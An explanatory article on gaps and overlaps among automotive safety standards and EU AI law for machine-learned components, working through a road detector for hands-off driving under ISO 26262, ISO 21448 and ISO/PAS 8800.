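# Gaps and overlaps when several safety standards govern the same AI component

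## How safety standards and laws decide what they cover

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Makers of cars, medical devices, machines and aircraft now use such parts, and a single part often falls under several safety standards and laws. Different bodies wrote these standards and laws in different decades, with different accidents in mind. As a result, there are gaps, where none of them clearly covers a hazard, and overlaps, where two or more set requirements on the same matter, whether or not those requirements agree.

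A camera-based person detector, for example, uses a neural network trained on labelled pictures to estimate whether a person is in view and, if so, where. Suppose a supplier sells the same detector to four customers. A carmaker connects it to the emergency brake. A robot manufacturer uses it to stop a robot arm when somebody walks into its working area. A lift company uses it to hold the doors open, and a doorbell company uses it to switch on the porch light.

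All four products may use the same network file, with the same error rate on the same pictures, but different rules apply to each. The car's detector is subject to vehicle law and a group of voluntary car standards, while the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies almost only through vehicle law. The robot comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and since July 2026 the AI Act has applied to its detector in much the same indirect way. The lift comes under the EU's lifts directive, and the AI Act will apply directly to its detector from August 2028. The doorbell's detector probably won't have to meet any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because a missed detection only leaves the porch dark.

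### Four limits

These differences all come from the limits that committees and legislators set when they wrote each standard or law, not from how the network works. Four limits account for most of them: the cause of the harm, the object under examination, the person who bears the duty, and the stage of the product's life.

Cause matters most in the car standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, and its ISO 26262 series deals with functional safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the series to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. If a memory chip fails, or a programming error freezes the detector, that is a matter for ISO 26262. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, meaning shortcomings in specification or performance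 that can hurt someone although nothing is broken. A detector that overlooks a man in a dark coat at dusk, with every chip and every line of code working as built, is a case for ISO 21448. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) singles out machine learning as a technology to which such shortcomings are relevant. (A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, is about AI in road vehicles specifically.)

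Engineers who follow ISO 21448 have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while an assistance function is on. The standard excludes "feature abuse", which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It also excludes cybersecurity threats. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses.

These borders are open to interpretation. ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, meaning an error built into the design. ISO 26262 would then cover the man in the dark coat as well. ISO replies that the remedies differ. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and guard against departures from it, while engineers who apply ISO 21448 question the function itself. This division is sensible but harder to apply to a trained network. Nobody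 wrote down the intended output for each possible picture, so missing the man may not depart from any specification.

Under the AI Act, a component can count as safety-relevant because its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give that phrase a broad meaning that includes false negatives, false positives, late outputs and performance that drifts over time. On that reading, a person detector that misses a man in a dark coat has malfunctioned under the AI Act but, on ISO's usual division, not under ISO 26262. A manufacturer that copied its ISO 26262 list of malfunctions into its AI Act paperwork would leave out the most typical way a person detector goes wrong.

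The object is what an assessor examines. It can be a single component, a system of several components, or the whole product. In ISO 26262, a component is a separable part below the system level, such as a microcontroller, but engineers analyse hazards at the level of the vehicle. Testing a component alone can miss differences in risk between products. A detector that drops one frame in a hundred would get the same test result wherever it is used. It may do no harm in a car whose tracking software bridges the missing frame, but it could injure someone beside a machine that restarts as soon as the picture looks empty.

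Standards also differ in the types of product they cover, sometimes in ways an outsider would not guess. ISO 26262, for example, does not cover mopeds or one-off systems in special vehicles, such as systems designed for drivers with disabilities.

Standards and laws also set who bears each duty. The ISO 26262 series sets requirements for how customers and suppliers work together, so a carmaker and the firm that sells it a detector have to settle who does which safety work. The driver bears no duty, even though engineers who follow ISO 21448 prepare for an inattentive one. The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It places some on the deployer, the firm or public body that uses the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026), which amended the AI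 Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers who publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless they are publishing a general-purpose AI model.

Finally, standards differ in how much of a product's life they cover. ISO 26262 follows a product from development through production, operation and service to decommissioning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, included measures for design, verification and validation but stopped at the product's release. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, including monitoring of incidents in the field. The addition might have mattered little for a brake cylinder, but it matters for a person detector,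 which learns from pictures of streets, because electric scooters and new kinds of clothing appear there after training ends.

### How gaps and overlaps arise

Each limit can produce gaps, which no regime covers, and overlaps, which more than one regime covers. The examples below use the person detector where it fits.

| Limit | How a gap arises | How an overlap arises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Every regime excludes the cause or leaves it to another. *A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the hands-on sensor: no fault, arguably no cyberattack, and too deliberate for ISO 21448.* | Two regimes include the same cause. *Foreseeable misuse of an emergency brake comes under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.* |
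| Object | The part belongs to a product that the regime does not reach. *The law requires no outside assessment of a certain machine, so the AI Act's high-risk rules pass over its detector, however badly a miss could end.* | One thing is both a product and a part of a product. *A firm sells the detector separately as safety software for machines, and a machine builder then installs it.* |
| Addressee | The party with the duty lacks the knowledge, and the party with the knowledge has no duty. *A lift company builds its detector on open-source software whose authors owe it no documentation.* | One firm holds two legal roles. *The lift company is a manufacturer under lift law and a provider under the AI Act.* |
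| Stage | The rules begin too late or end too early. *Scooter riders appear on the streets after release, and a standard that ends with release puts nobody in charge of noticing.* | Two regimes cover the same period. *A report of a missed pedestrian concerns both the ISO 26262 team and the ISO 21448 team until someone finds the cause.* |

People in industry tend to complain about overlaps between standards because they cost money, but overlaps can also lead to gaps, which seem more serious. The overview of causes in ISO 21448, for example, lists foreseeable misuse, weather and other road users under both that standard and ISO 26262. If the team responsible for ISO 26262 assumes the ISO 21448 team is handling misuse, and vice versa, neither will handle it. Only an explicit division of the work prevents this, and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 already suggested that the development parties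 agree early in the project on who is responsible for what.

### Voluntary standards, laws and harmonised standards

How much a gap or overlap matters also depends on whether anyone has to follow the rules. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are voluntary standards, in which committees of experts have set down good practice. ISO does not require companies to follow them, although customers may insist on them in contracts. A law binds everyone it addresses, and authorities can enforce it with fines or take a product off the market.

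EU product law has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard. The law states in general terms what a product must achieve, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited the resulting standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may choose another way to meet the requirements, but must then make its own case that it is good enough.

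The AI Act's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, shows how long the steps can take. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published EN 18286 by the end of July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, the standard began to give a legal presumption of conformity on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. A firm that adopted EN 18286 in August had no such presumption until then, although it did the same work as a firm that adopted the standard in November.

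Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so meeting it does not show that a detector finds people at dusk. In October 2026 the Act's other standards were still in development.

Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. The AI Act keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The only standard available so far covers quality management, which is a separate duty of the provider, so harmonised standards alone cannot yet satisfy this condition. Manufacturers that want to assess their own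 products therefore have a strong practical interest in standards that are formally voluntary.

### The AI Act's two routes into regulated products

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or must itself be such a product. Second, that law must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale. Under a definition that legislators tightened in 2026, a safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

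The European Commission's draft guidelines give the detector in the robot's working area as an example of a safety function. They also include obstacle detection at lift doors, but for a different reason, which is that a malfunction could injure a passenger. That risk is enough even if the lift company bought the system simply to make the lift run efficiently.

The Commission reads the third-party assessment condition as depending on how strictly the product law treats that kind of product, so a manufacturer that chooses to assess its own product against harmonised standards does not avoid the high-risk class by doing so. The 2026 amendment excluded products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a wireless doorbell could need an outside check of its radio and still not meet the condition.

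A system outside the high-risk class is still subject to safety law. *Recital 166*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that such systems should nevertheless be safe and refers to the General Product Safety Regulation. The doorbell company therefore has a general duty to sell a safe product, but no AI-specific requirements on training data or human oversight.

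If a system meets both conditions, how the AI Act applies depends on which section of Annex I lists the product law. Section A includes the laws on toys, recreational craft, lifts and medical devices; the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* gives the list as amended. For products covered by these laws, the AI Act applies directly, alongside the product law. The lift company must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and whoever assesses the lift will also assess compliance with those requirements, as part of the procedure that lift law already prescribes.

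Legislators knew that this route creates overlaps and provided some relief. Providers may do the AI-specific work within the risk and quality management systems they already run. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts (binding rules made under powers the AI Act gives it) that specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that particular AI Act requirements can be limited. The Commission has yet to write these acts, so it is not yet clear how much manufacturers will save.

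Section B contains the laws on vehicles, civil aviation and rail, among others. The amended Article 2(2) exempts these products from nearly all of the AI Act. Article 6(1) still applies, as do a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 still give the older, slightly shorter list. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) apply only to the extent that the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

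So the detector in the car can be classified as a high-risk AI system and yet not have to meet any high-risk requirements under the AI Act itself. Those requirements are to come through new rules that the Commission writes under vehicle law. The preamble to the 2026 amendment says that sector laws will incorporate them "in due course", without giving a date.

The division between Section A and Section B is political, and it changed in 2026. During negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B. The presidency of the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the national governments, reported in an April note that such a radical change had no support. It objected that medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. Parliament and the Council eventually moved only machinery, and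 gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to put equivalent requirements into machinery law.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Originally, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU cited the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

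The dates are less strict for products already on sale. If the lift company lawfully sells even one unit of its door detector before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 similarly exempts systems that were already in production or under development when it came out. In both cases, two identical detectors can face different requirements because one design was sold or entered development earlier.

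## A road detector for hands-off driving under three car standards

Some cars let drivers take their hands off the steering wheel on suitable roads. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Hands-off driving is Level 2 because the driver still has to supervise. The manufacturer limits the function to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. A typical ODD for hands-off driving is divided highways with clear lane markings.

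The car therefore has to work out what sort of road it is on, and a learned component often does that job. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues, all at the chip company Qualcomm, describes an example in which such a component gets the road wrong. The car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one but lies outside the ODD. The road detector places the car on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

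Assessments under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as built but aren't good enough, gave this event the same severity and controllability ratings. However, the event needed special safety work only under ISO 21448.

### Why ISO 26262 leaves the event to ordinary quality management

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment of the whole vehicle, in which they give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone, and runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

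A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest. The level determines how rigorous development has to be, such as which test methods and documents engineers must use. Unintended deployment of an airbag is an ASIL D hazard, and failure of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A. Events below ASIL A are labeled QM, for quality management, which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

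As long as no rating is 0, the table gives the same result as adding the three digits. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the hands-off event S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 (low probability) and C2 (normally controllable). The total is 6, so the event is QM, one point short of ASIL A.

| Assumption about the event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
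|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Abbaspour and colleagues rated it | S2 | E2 | C2 | QM |
| Drivers often react too late | S2 | E2 | C3 | ASIL A |
| The confusing roads are more common | S2 | E3 | C2 | ASIL A |
| The car hits oncoming traffic | S3 | E2 | C2 | ASIL A |
| Late reactions and more common roads | S2 | E3 | C3 | ASIL B |

All three ratings are open to challenge. Many motorways run beside another large road, and some people drive on such a motorway every day. The S2 rating is for a sideways collision with other vehicles, but in tracing the causes of the accident, Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a collision with oncoming traffic or surroundings, which could easily be S3.

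Controllability is the most doubtful of the three ratings. In the space for a safety goal, the team wrote that the event was not safety-relevant because the "driver is responsible for ensuring safe ODD activation". But ISO 26262 rates what a driver can do in time, and a driver who is fully responsible for a car can still fail to control it. Abbaspour and colleagues later weaken their own rating by noting that drivers may not know the ODD conditions for hands-off driving. A driver who doesn't know them has no reason to distrust the offer.

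This problem is older than hands-off driving. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, warned that drivers become complacent when they overestimate an assistance system, and that automation can erode the skills they need to step in. ISO 26262 treats a driver's failure to keep monitoring as foreseeable misuse. Salay and colleagues thought this too simple, because such changes in behaviour can make driving less safe without any malfunction or misuse. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver, but they are concerned with vehicles that have no driver. The problem is less obvious in hands-off driving because the analysis can include a driver, even though that driver may not be ready to steer.

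So the QM rating is defensible, but only just, and a different team could reasonably have arrived at ASIL A.

### The same event under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 has no ASILs. Engineers look for hazardous vehicle behaviour and rate how severe and controllable its consequences are. Unless they can then set the behaviour aside, they must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and show that the car stays within that limit. Abbaspour and colleagues again rated the hands-off event S2 and C2, and concluded that it needed a residual-risk assessment.

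Abbaspour and colleagues state the rule inconsistently. Their table for this event gives the condition as severity *and* controllability above zero, but their conclusion gives it as severity *or* controllability. The standard supports "and". Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 clause by clause. By their account, engineers may drop a hazardous behaviour if every hazard it causes is either controllable in general or harmless, and must keep it if at least one hazard is neither. The forerunner of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2019) had the same test, with an example of unintended emergency braking in which both ratings are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues probably reached "or" by negating the test for dropping a behaviour, "controllable or harmless", without changing "or" to "and".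 The correct negation is "not fully controllable and harmful".

The two readings give the same answer for the hands-off event. They can differ for the opposite error, in which the detector fails to recognise a real motorway and the car doesn't offer hands-off driving. Nobody gets hurt, so severity is 0 and the analysis can stop. On the "or" reading, however, a controllability rating above zero would be enough to continue the analysis, and engineers would have to assess the safety risk of the car not offering hands-off driving.

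ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can reach different results from the same severity and controllability ratings because ISO 26262 includes exposure in its rating and the entry test in ISO 21448 doesn't. Abbaspour and colleagues correctly point to events with S1 and C1, which ISO 26262 rates QM however often they occur, but the hands-off event has S2 and C2. It is QM only because exposure is low, and at E4 it would be ASIL B. Under ISO 21448, engineers consider exposure later, when they set targets. ISO gives the example of unintended braking, which causes a rear-end crash only if another vehicle is following, so engineers may take into account how often one is. The rarity of a situation can therefore reduce the amount of evidence a manufacturer needs under ISO 21448, but the manufacturer still needs to do an assessment.

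An assessment starts with an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable. Betschinske and colleagues cite an example from the annexes of ISO 21448, in which an emergency brake may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate this limit by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and may add a safety factor. They then turn the criterion into a validation target, such as a distance of test driving with a pass mark. For the road detector, a team might compare wrong activations with how often drivers steering manually leave their lane on similar roads.

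Abbaspour and colleagues did not take this step. They assumed for the sake of discussion that the estimated risk was too high, then derived countermeasures. Their example therefore shows that an event with a QM rating can require an assessment under ISO 21448, but it doesn't show that the detector is dangerous.

The two analyses also assign responsibility differently. The ISO 26262 analysis relies on the driver to notice that the road is the wrong one, although the manufacturer knows far more about where the function works. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to keep the risk of a wrong offer acceptably low.

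### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends the concepts in ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full International Standard needs.

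ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to the other two standards or to more specific ones. Its guidance becomes relevant once engineers have allocated safety requirements to an AI component, or can foresee doing so. If a firm stops at the QM rating and skips the ISO 21448 analysis, the road detector gets no safety requirements and the firm has no occasion to apply the AI guidance, even though the detector may be the AI component that needs the most attention. Abbaspour and colleagues say that people in the industry mistake QM components for components without ISO 21448 hazards, though they give no figures on how often.

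In the worked example, the team did carry out the ISO 21448 analysis and derived a general requirement that the car use diverse sensing to make sure it is inside its ODD. They then followed ISO/PAS 8800 to turn this into nine requirements for the detector. For instance, the detector has to:

- combine satellite positioning, camera and radar;
- lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is off by up to 5 metres;
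- perform about equally well in urban, suburban and rural areas, and on wet and dry roads;
- compute a confidence score at least five times a second, with a takeover alert and controlled braking if the score falls below 0.80.

The team set the numbers itself. ISO considers AI applications too varied for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so it focuses on how to build an argument for each project.

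The confidence threshold requirement works when the detector is unsure, but a road that looks like a motorway may well produce a confident mistake. ISO had already singled out such errors for designers to consider, because a system can ignore values with low confidence. Another requirement has the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds. On a motorway, that could cause the kind of rear-end collision that ISO 21448 uses as its standard example, so this countermeasure needs its own hazard analysis.

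The team's documents also differ on whether the car needs a safe state, meaning a condition it should go to when something fails. The ISO 26262 analysis lists the safe state as "not applicable", but under the AI requirements for the same function, the car must request one within 100 milliseconds. An engineer with only the ISO 26262 analysis would not know that the car needed one.

ISO/PAS 8800 also extends safety work to the training data. Engineers analyse a dataset for shortcomings that could affect safety, set requirements for it, check that it meets them and maintain it afterwards. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, each AI safety requirement should be traceable to requirements on the data, and vice versa. For the road detector, the requirement to tell the two roads apart would lead to a requirement for enough pictures of roads beside motorways, in rain and at night as well as in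 sunshine. ISO 26262 has no natural place for such a requirement, since conventional components such as brake controllers are not trained on photographs.

The detector could be wrong about whether the car is on a motorway because of a gap in the training data, a mislabelled picture, a software error or a damaged memory cell. These all look the same to the driver, but engineers need to know the cause because more training pictures won't fix a damaged memory cell. ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. The document includes a causal model with classes of root causes, which engineers use to derive requirements and countermeasures.

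After release, the manufacturer has to collect field data, evaluate the risk and periodically re-examine its safety argument. If it retrains the detector, it has to validate and approve the new version before sending it to cars. This work matters for a road detector because roads keep changing. One of the nine requirements is that the car update its map at least every 24 hours, but updating the map doesn't train the detector on new junctions.

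### Fault or functional insufficiency?

The double assessment reflects the unsettled question of whether a trained network's wrong prediction is a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 covers, or a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers.

In 2017, when ISO 21448 was still in development, Salay and colleagues asked how far ISO 26262 alone could accommodate machine learning. A network can have faults of its own, for example in its structure, learning algorithm or training set. But these faults can only make the output wrong more often, and ordinary software also usually fails by giving a wrong output for some input. They concluded that at least the standard's existing recommendations for analysing failures still applied.

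The difficulty was that ISO 26262 assumes engineers fully specify what a component should do and can check each step of development against that specification. A training set is always incomplete, so it can't replace a specification. For some tasks, a complete specification may not be possible. Salay and colleagues asked, for example, what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be.

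They also went through the 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40% of those unit-level techniques made no sense for a learned component. For example, a rule against using the same variable name twice has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques carried over well, such as deliberately injecting faults, which can be done in a network by breaking links or changing weights. Drawing on this line of work, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, proposed fitting machine learning into the existing documents and phases of ISO 26262, with ideas from the forerunner of ISO 21448. They argued that a separate standard would take a lot of work and might duplicate or contradict the existing ones. ISO wrote a separate document anyway, ISO/PAS 8800,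 though it leans heavily on the two older standards.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) raise a more recent objection in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system. At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. They point out that other industries treat a sensor's shortcomings as a matter of functional safety, and that nobody *intends* a system to overlook a pedestrian. Keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent takes effort, and they see a risk that neither set will cover some responsibilities. But they also find ISO 26262 in its current form unsuitable for perception, because engineers who follow it are supposed to resolve every error they identify. No current system detects every pedestrian at 50 metres under all conditions, however long its makers work on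 it.

The definitions don't settle where the line between the two standards falls. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that ISO 21448 defines a functional insufficiency by its contribution to "hazardous behaviour", a term neither standard defines. The diagrams in ISO 21448 in turn explain hazardous behaviour as something functional insufficiencies cause. Putze and colleagues suggest breaking the circle by defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm. That would make ISO 21448 more coherent, but a faulty chip can also produce such behaviour, so the line would still depend on the cause.

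For the road detector, "fault" is a more lenient label than "functional insufficiency", even though it brings in ISO 26262 with its ASILs. If the wrong verdict is a fault, it has a QM rating, and ordinary quality management is enough. If it is a functional insufficiency, the manufacturer has to find the conditions that trigger it, set an acceptance criterion, test against it and monitor cars in use. For a function rated ASIL D, a manufacturer that called the error a fault would have to do a great deal of work, including removing errors that nobody knows how to remove entirely. A firm that wanted to save work would therefore be tempted to call errors faults in its QM components and insufficiencies in the others.

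Salay and colleagues' analysis suggests a more principled way to separate systematic faults from insufficiencies. They noted that engineers can specify the data carefully and check the dataset against that specification, even when nobody can fully specify the network's output. Suppose the data requirements call for 5,000 pictures of roads beside motorways, and the training set contains 50. Somebody has departed from the specification, and it seems right to treat the result as a systematic fault. If the training set contains all 5,000 and the detector still confuses the roads, that is an insufficiency. It is also an insufficiency if nobody thought to ask for such pictures, because then the specification itself falls short. This distinction is workable, but engineers can only make it after they have found the cause. Until then, it is sensible to do the ISO 21448 analysis whatever the ASIL,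 as Abbaspour and colleagues recommend for AI perception components.

A road detector may also need less machine learning than a pedestrian detector. Salay and colleagues advised conventional programming for whatever engineers can specify fully. Engineers can fully specify how to check whether a position lies inside a map boundary, so a programmer can write that check and test it in the traditional way. The learned component then handles the harder task of establishing where the car is.

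### From detector errors to accidents

Abbaspour and colleagues present their requirements as a proof of concept, so the figures are illustrative. They are still worth checking, because a real project would have to fill the gaps in them.

Under one requirement, the detector must be right at least 99% of the time about whether the car is inside the ODD and make at most one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. If it classifies as often as it outputs its confidence score, five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% limit then allows 1,800 errors, but the ten-hour limit allows only one, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.9994%.

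The two parts match only if the detector makes 100 classifications in ten hours, or one every six minutes. That could make sense if a classification covers a whole stretch of road, but Abbaspour and colleagues don't say what counts as one, so a carmaker and its supplier would have to define it. A detector that is wrong for a minute beside the same motorway produces 300 wrong outputs, but perhaps only one wrong offer to the driver.

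Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres for the whole vehicle. How many of the detector's errors may lead to such an event depends on how one counts the errors. It also depends on speed, because one limit is per hour and the other is per kilometre.

| Detector's error limit | Speed | Errors by distance | Share of errors that may lead to an undesired event |
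|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of outputs, at five a second | 100 km/h | 1.8 per km | At most 1 in 1.8 million |
| One error in ten hours | 100 km/h | 1 per 1,000 km | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| One error in ten hours | 50 km/h | 1 per 500 km | At most 1 in 2,000 |

Is one in 1,000 realistic? *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents an error model for AI in driving automation, contains the relevant formula. The probability of a hazardous scenario is the probability of the conditions that make a crash possible, multiplied by the probability of hazardous behaviour under those conditions:

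P(behaviour and conditions) = P(behaviour | conditions) × P(conditions)

We can estimate the chance that a road detector error leads to an uncorrected lane departure by multiplying the chances of each step, here using invented numbers. Suppose half of the errors place the car on a motorway when it isn't on one, and a fifth of those last long enough for the car to offer hands-off driving. Half of the drivers accept, the car leaves its lane in one in ten of these cases, and the driver fails to correct it in one in ten of those. The product is 1 in 2,000, which meets the target at 100 km/h. If drivers instead fail to correct one in four departures, the product is 1 in 800, which misses the target. The result depends on how well drivers can control the car, which is also the most doubtful part of the QM rating.

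The result also depends on how an undesired event is defined. Abbaspour and colleagues give collisions and unsafe exits from the ODD as examples. If hands-off driving on the wrong road already counts as an event, the last two steps no longer apply. With the same invented numbers, one error in 20 would then lead to an event. That is one event every 20,000 km, fifty times the target rate.

An average error rate can also hide a local problem. A detector might make one error per 1,000 km across the country and yet fail every morning on the same road outside Stuttgart. The 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 required both a low probability of hazardous events and the absence of any particular scenario in which the car systematically behaves unacceptably, such as a structure that triggers the emergency brake every time.

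Component targets are attractive because engineers can test them quickly. Betschinske and colleagues note that the example in ISO 21448 uses a Poisson model, which treats events as independent and equally likely at any time. Under that model, a manufacturer needs about 3 million km of driving without an event, or 30,000 hours at 100 km/h, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one event per million kilometres. It needs only about 30 hours without an error to show with the same confidence that the detector makes at most one error per ten hours. But the manufacturer can substitute the shorter test only if it knows how errors lead to accidents.

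This is the subject of Werling and colleagues' main objection to ISO/PAS 8800. They argue that it assumes engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and other targets for the AI component, as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 supposedly direct. ISO 21448 does suggest such a breakdown for Level 3 and above, but in their view it doesn't clearly explain how to do it. Each document relies on work that the others don't explain. ISO could reply that ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on deriving AI safety requirements and openly leaves hazard and risk analysis to other documents. That describes its scope fairly, but a manufacturer still wouldn't know where the one in 1,000 should come from.

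Werling and colleagues exempt Levels 0 to 2 from this criticism because the driver is the fallback. In their example of a lane-keeping system, an extreme steering movement would overwhelm any driver, so a simple limiter rated ASIL D prevents it. Drivers can probably handle the milder errors that remain, which are usually rated QM. The manufacturer can then set a target for the whole vehicle, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and show on the road that the vehicle meets it.

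Hands-off driving is formally Level 2 and gets the same exemption. But the argument depends on the driver being able to correct the milder errors easily, which Werling and colleagues rate C1 in their example. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the hands-off event C2, even before considering that drivers may not know the ODD, so the objection seems to apply to the road detector too. They propose a loop in which engineers measure the risk, compare it with the target and tighten the requirements if necessary, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, but they don't work out the steps between a detector error and an accident.

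Werling and colleagues propose designing the system so that engineers can calculate those steps. In a simplified example, three different sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their errors are independent, the combined system has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of missing a pedestrian. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate, 100 times as many as in the example.

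The road detector also combines three kinds of sensor, but the assumption that they fail independently is harder to defend here. When the car is on a road beside a motorway, the satellite position may be a few metres off, the camera detects wide lanes and the radar picks up a crash barrier. All three then indicate the wrong road because the two roads are close together and look alike. Three sensors may be little better than one in the situation that matters, and a calculation that assumes independence would make the detector look far safer than it is.

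### The next editions

ISO is revising these standards at different speeds, and the third edition of ISO 26262 is the furthest along. Its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went to a twelve-week ballot as a draft International Standard on 14 October 2026, so voting runs into January 2027. UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the official release would come sometime in 2027, which still looks possible. The draft's scope excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, so a road detector that works as built but confuses two roads would remain a matter for other standards. The draft also keeps the 2018 edition's exemption for systems already in production or under development.

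The next edition of ISO 21448 is at a much earlier stage. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. Its scope still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, so the division between the two standards seems likely to continue.

ISO plans a series of full International Standards for AI under the number 8800. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Later parts may cover specific methods such as machine learning. The scopes of Parts 1 and 2 refer to "AI errors", whereas ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. If the committee keeps the new wording, engineers might be able to start work on a wrong prediction without first deciding what kind of error it is.

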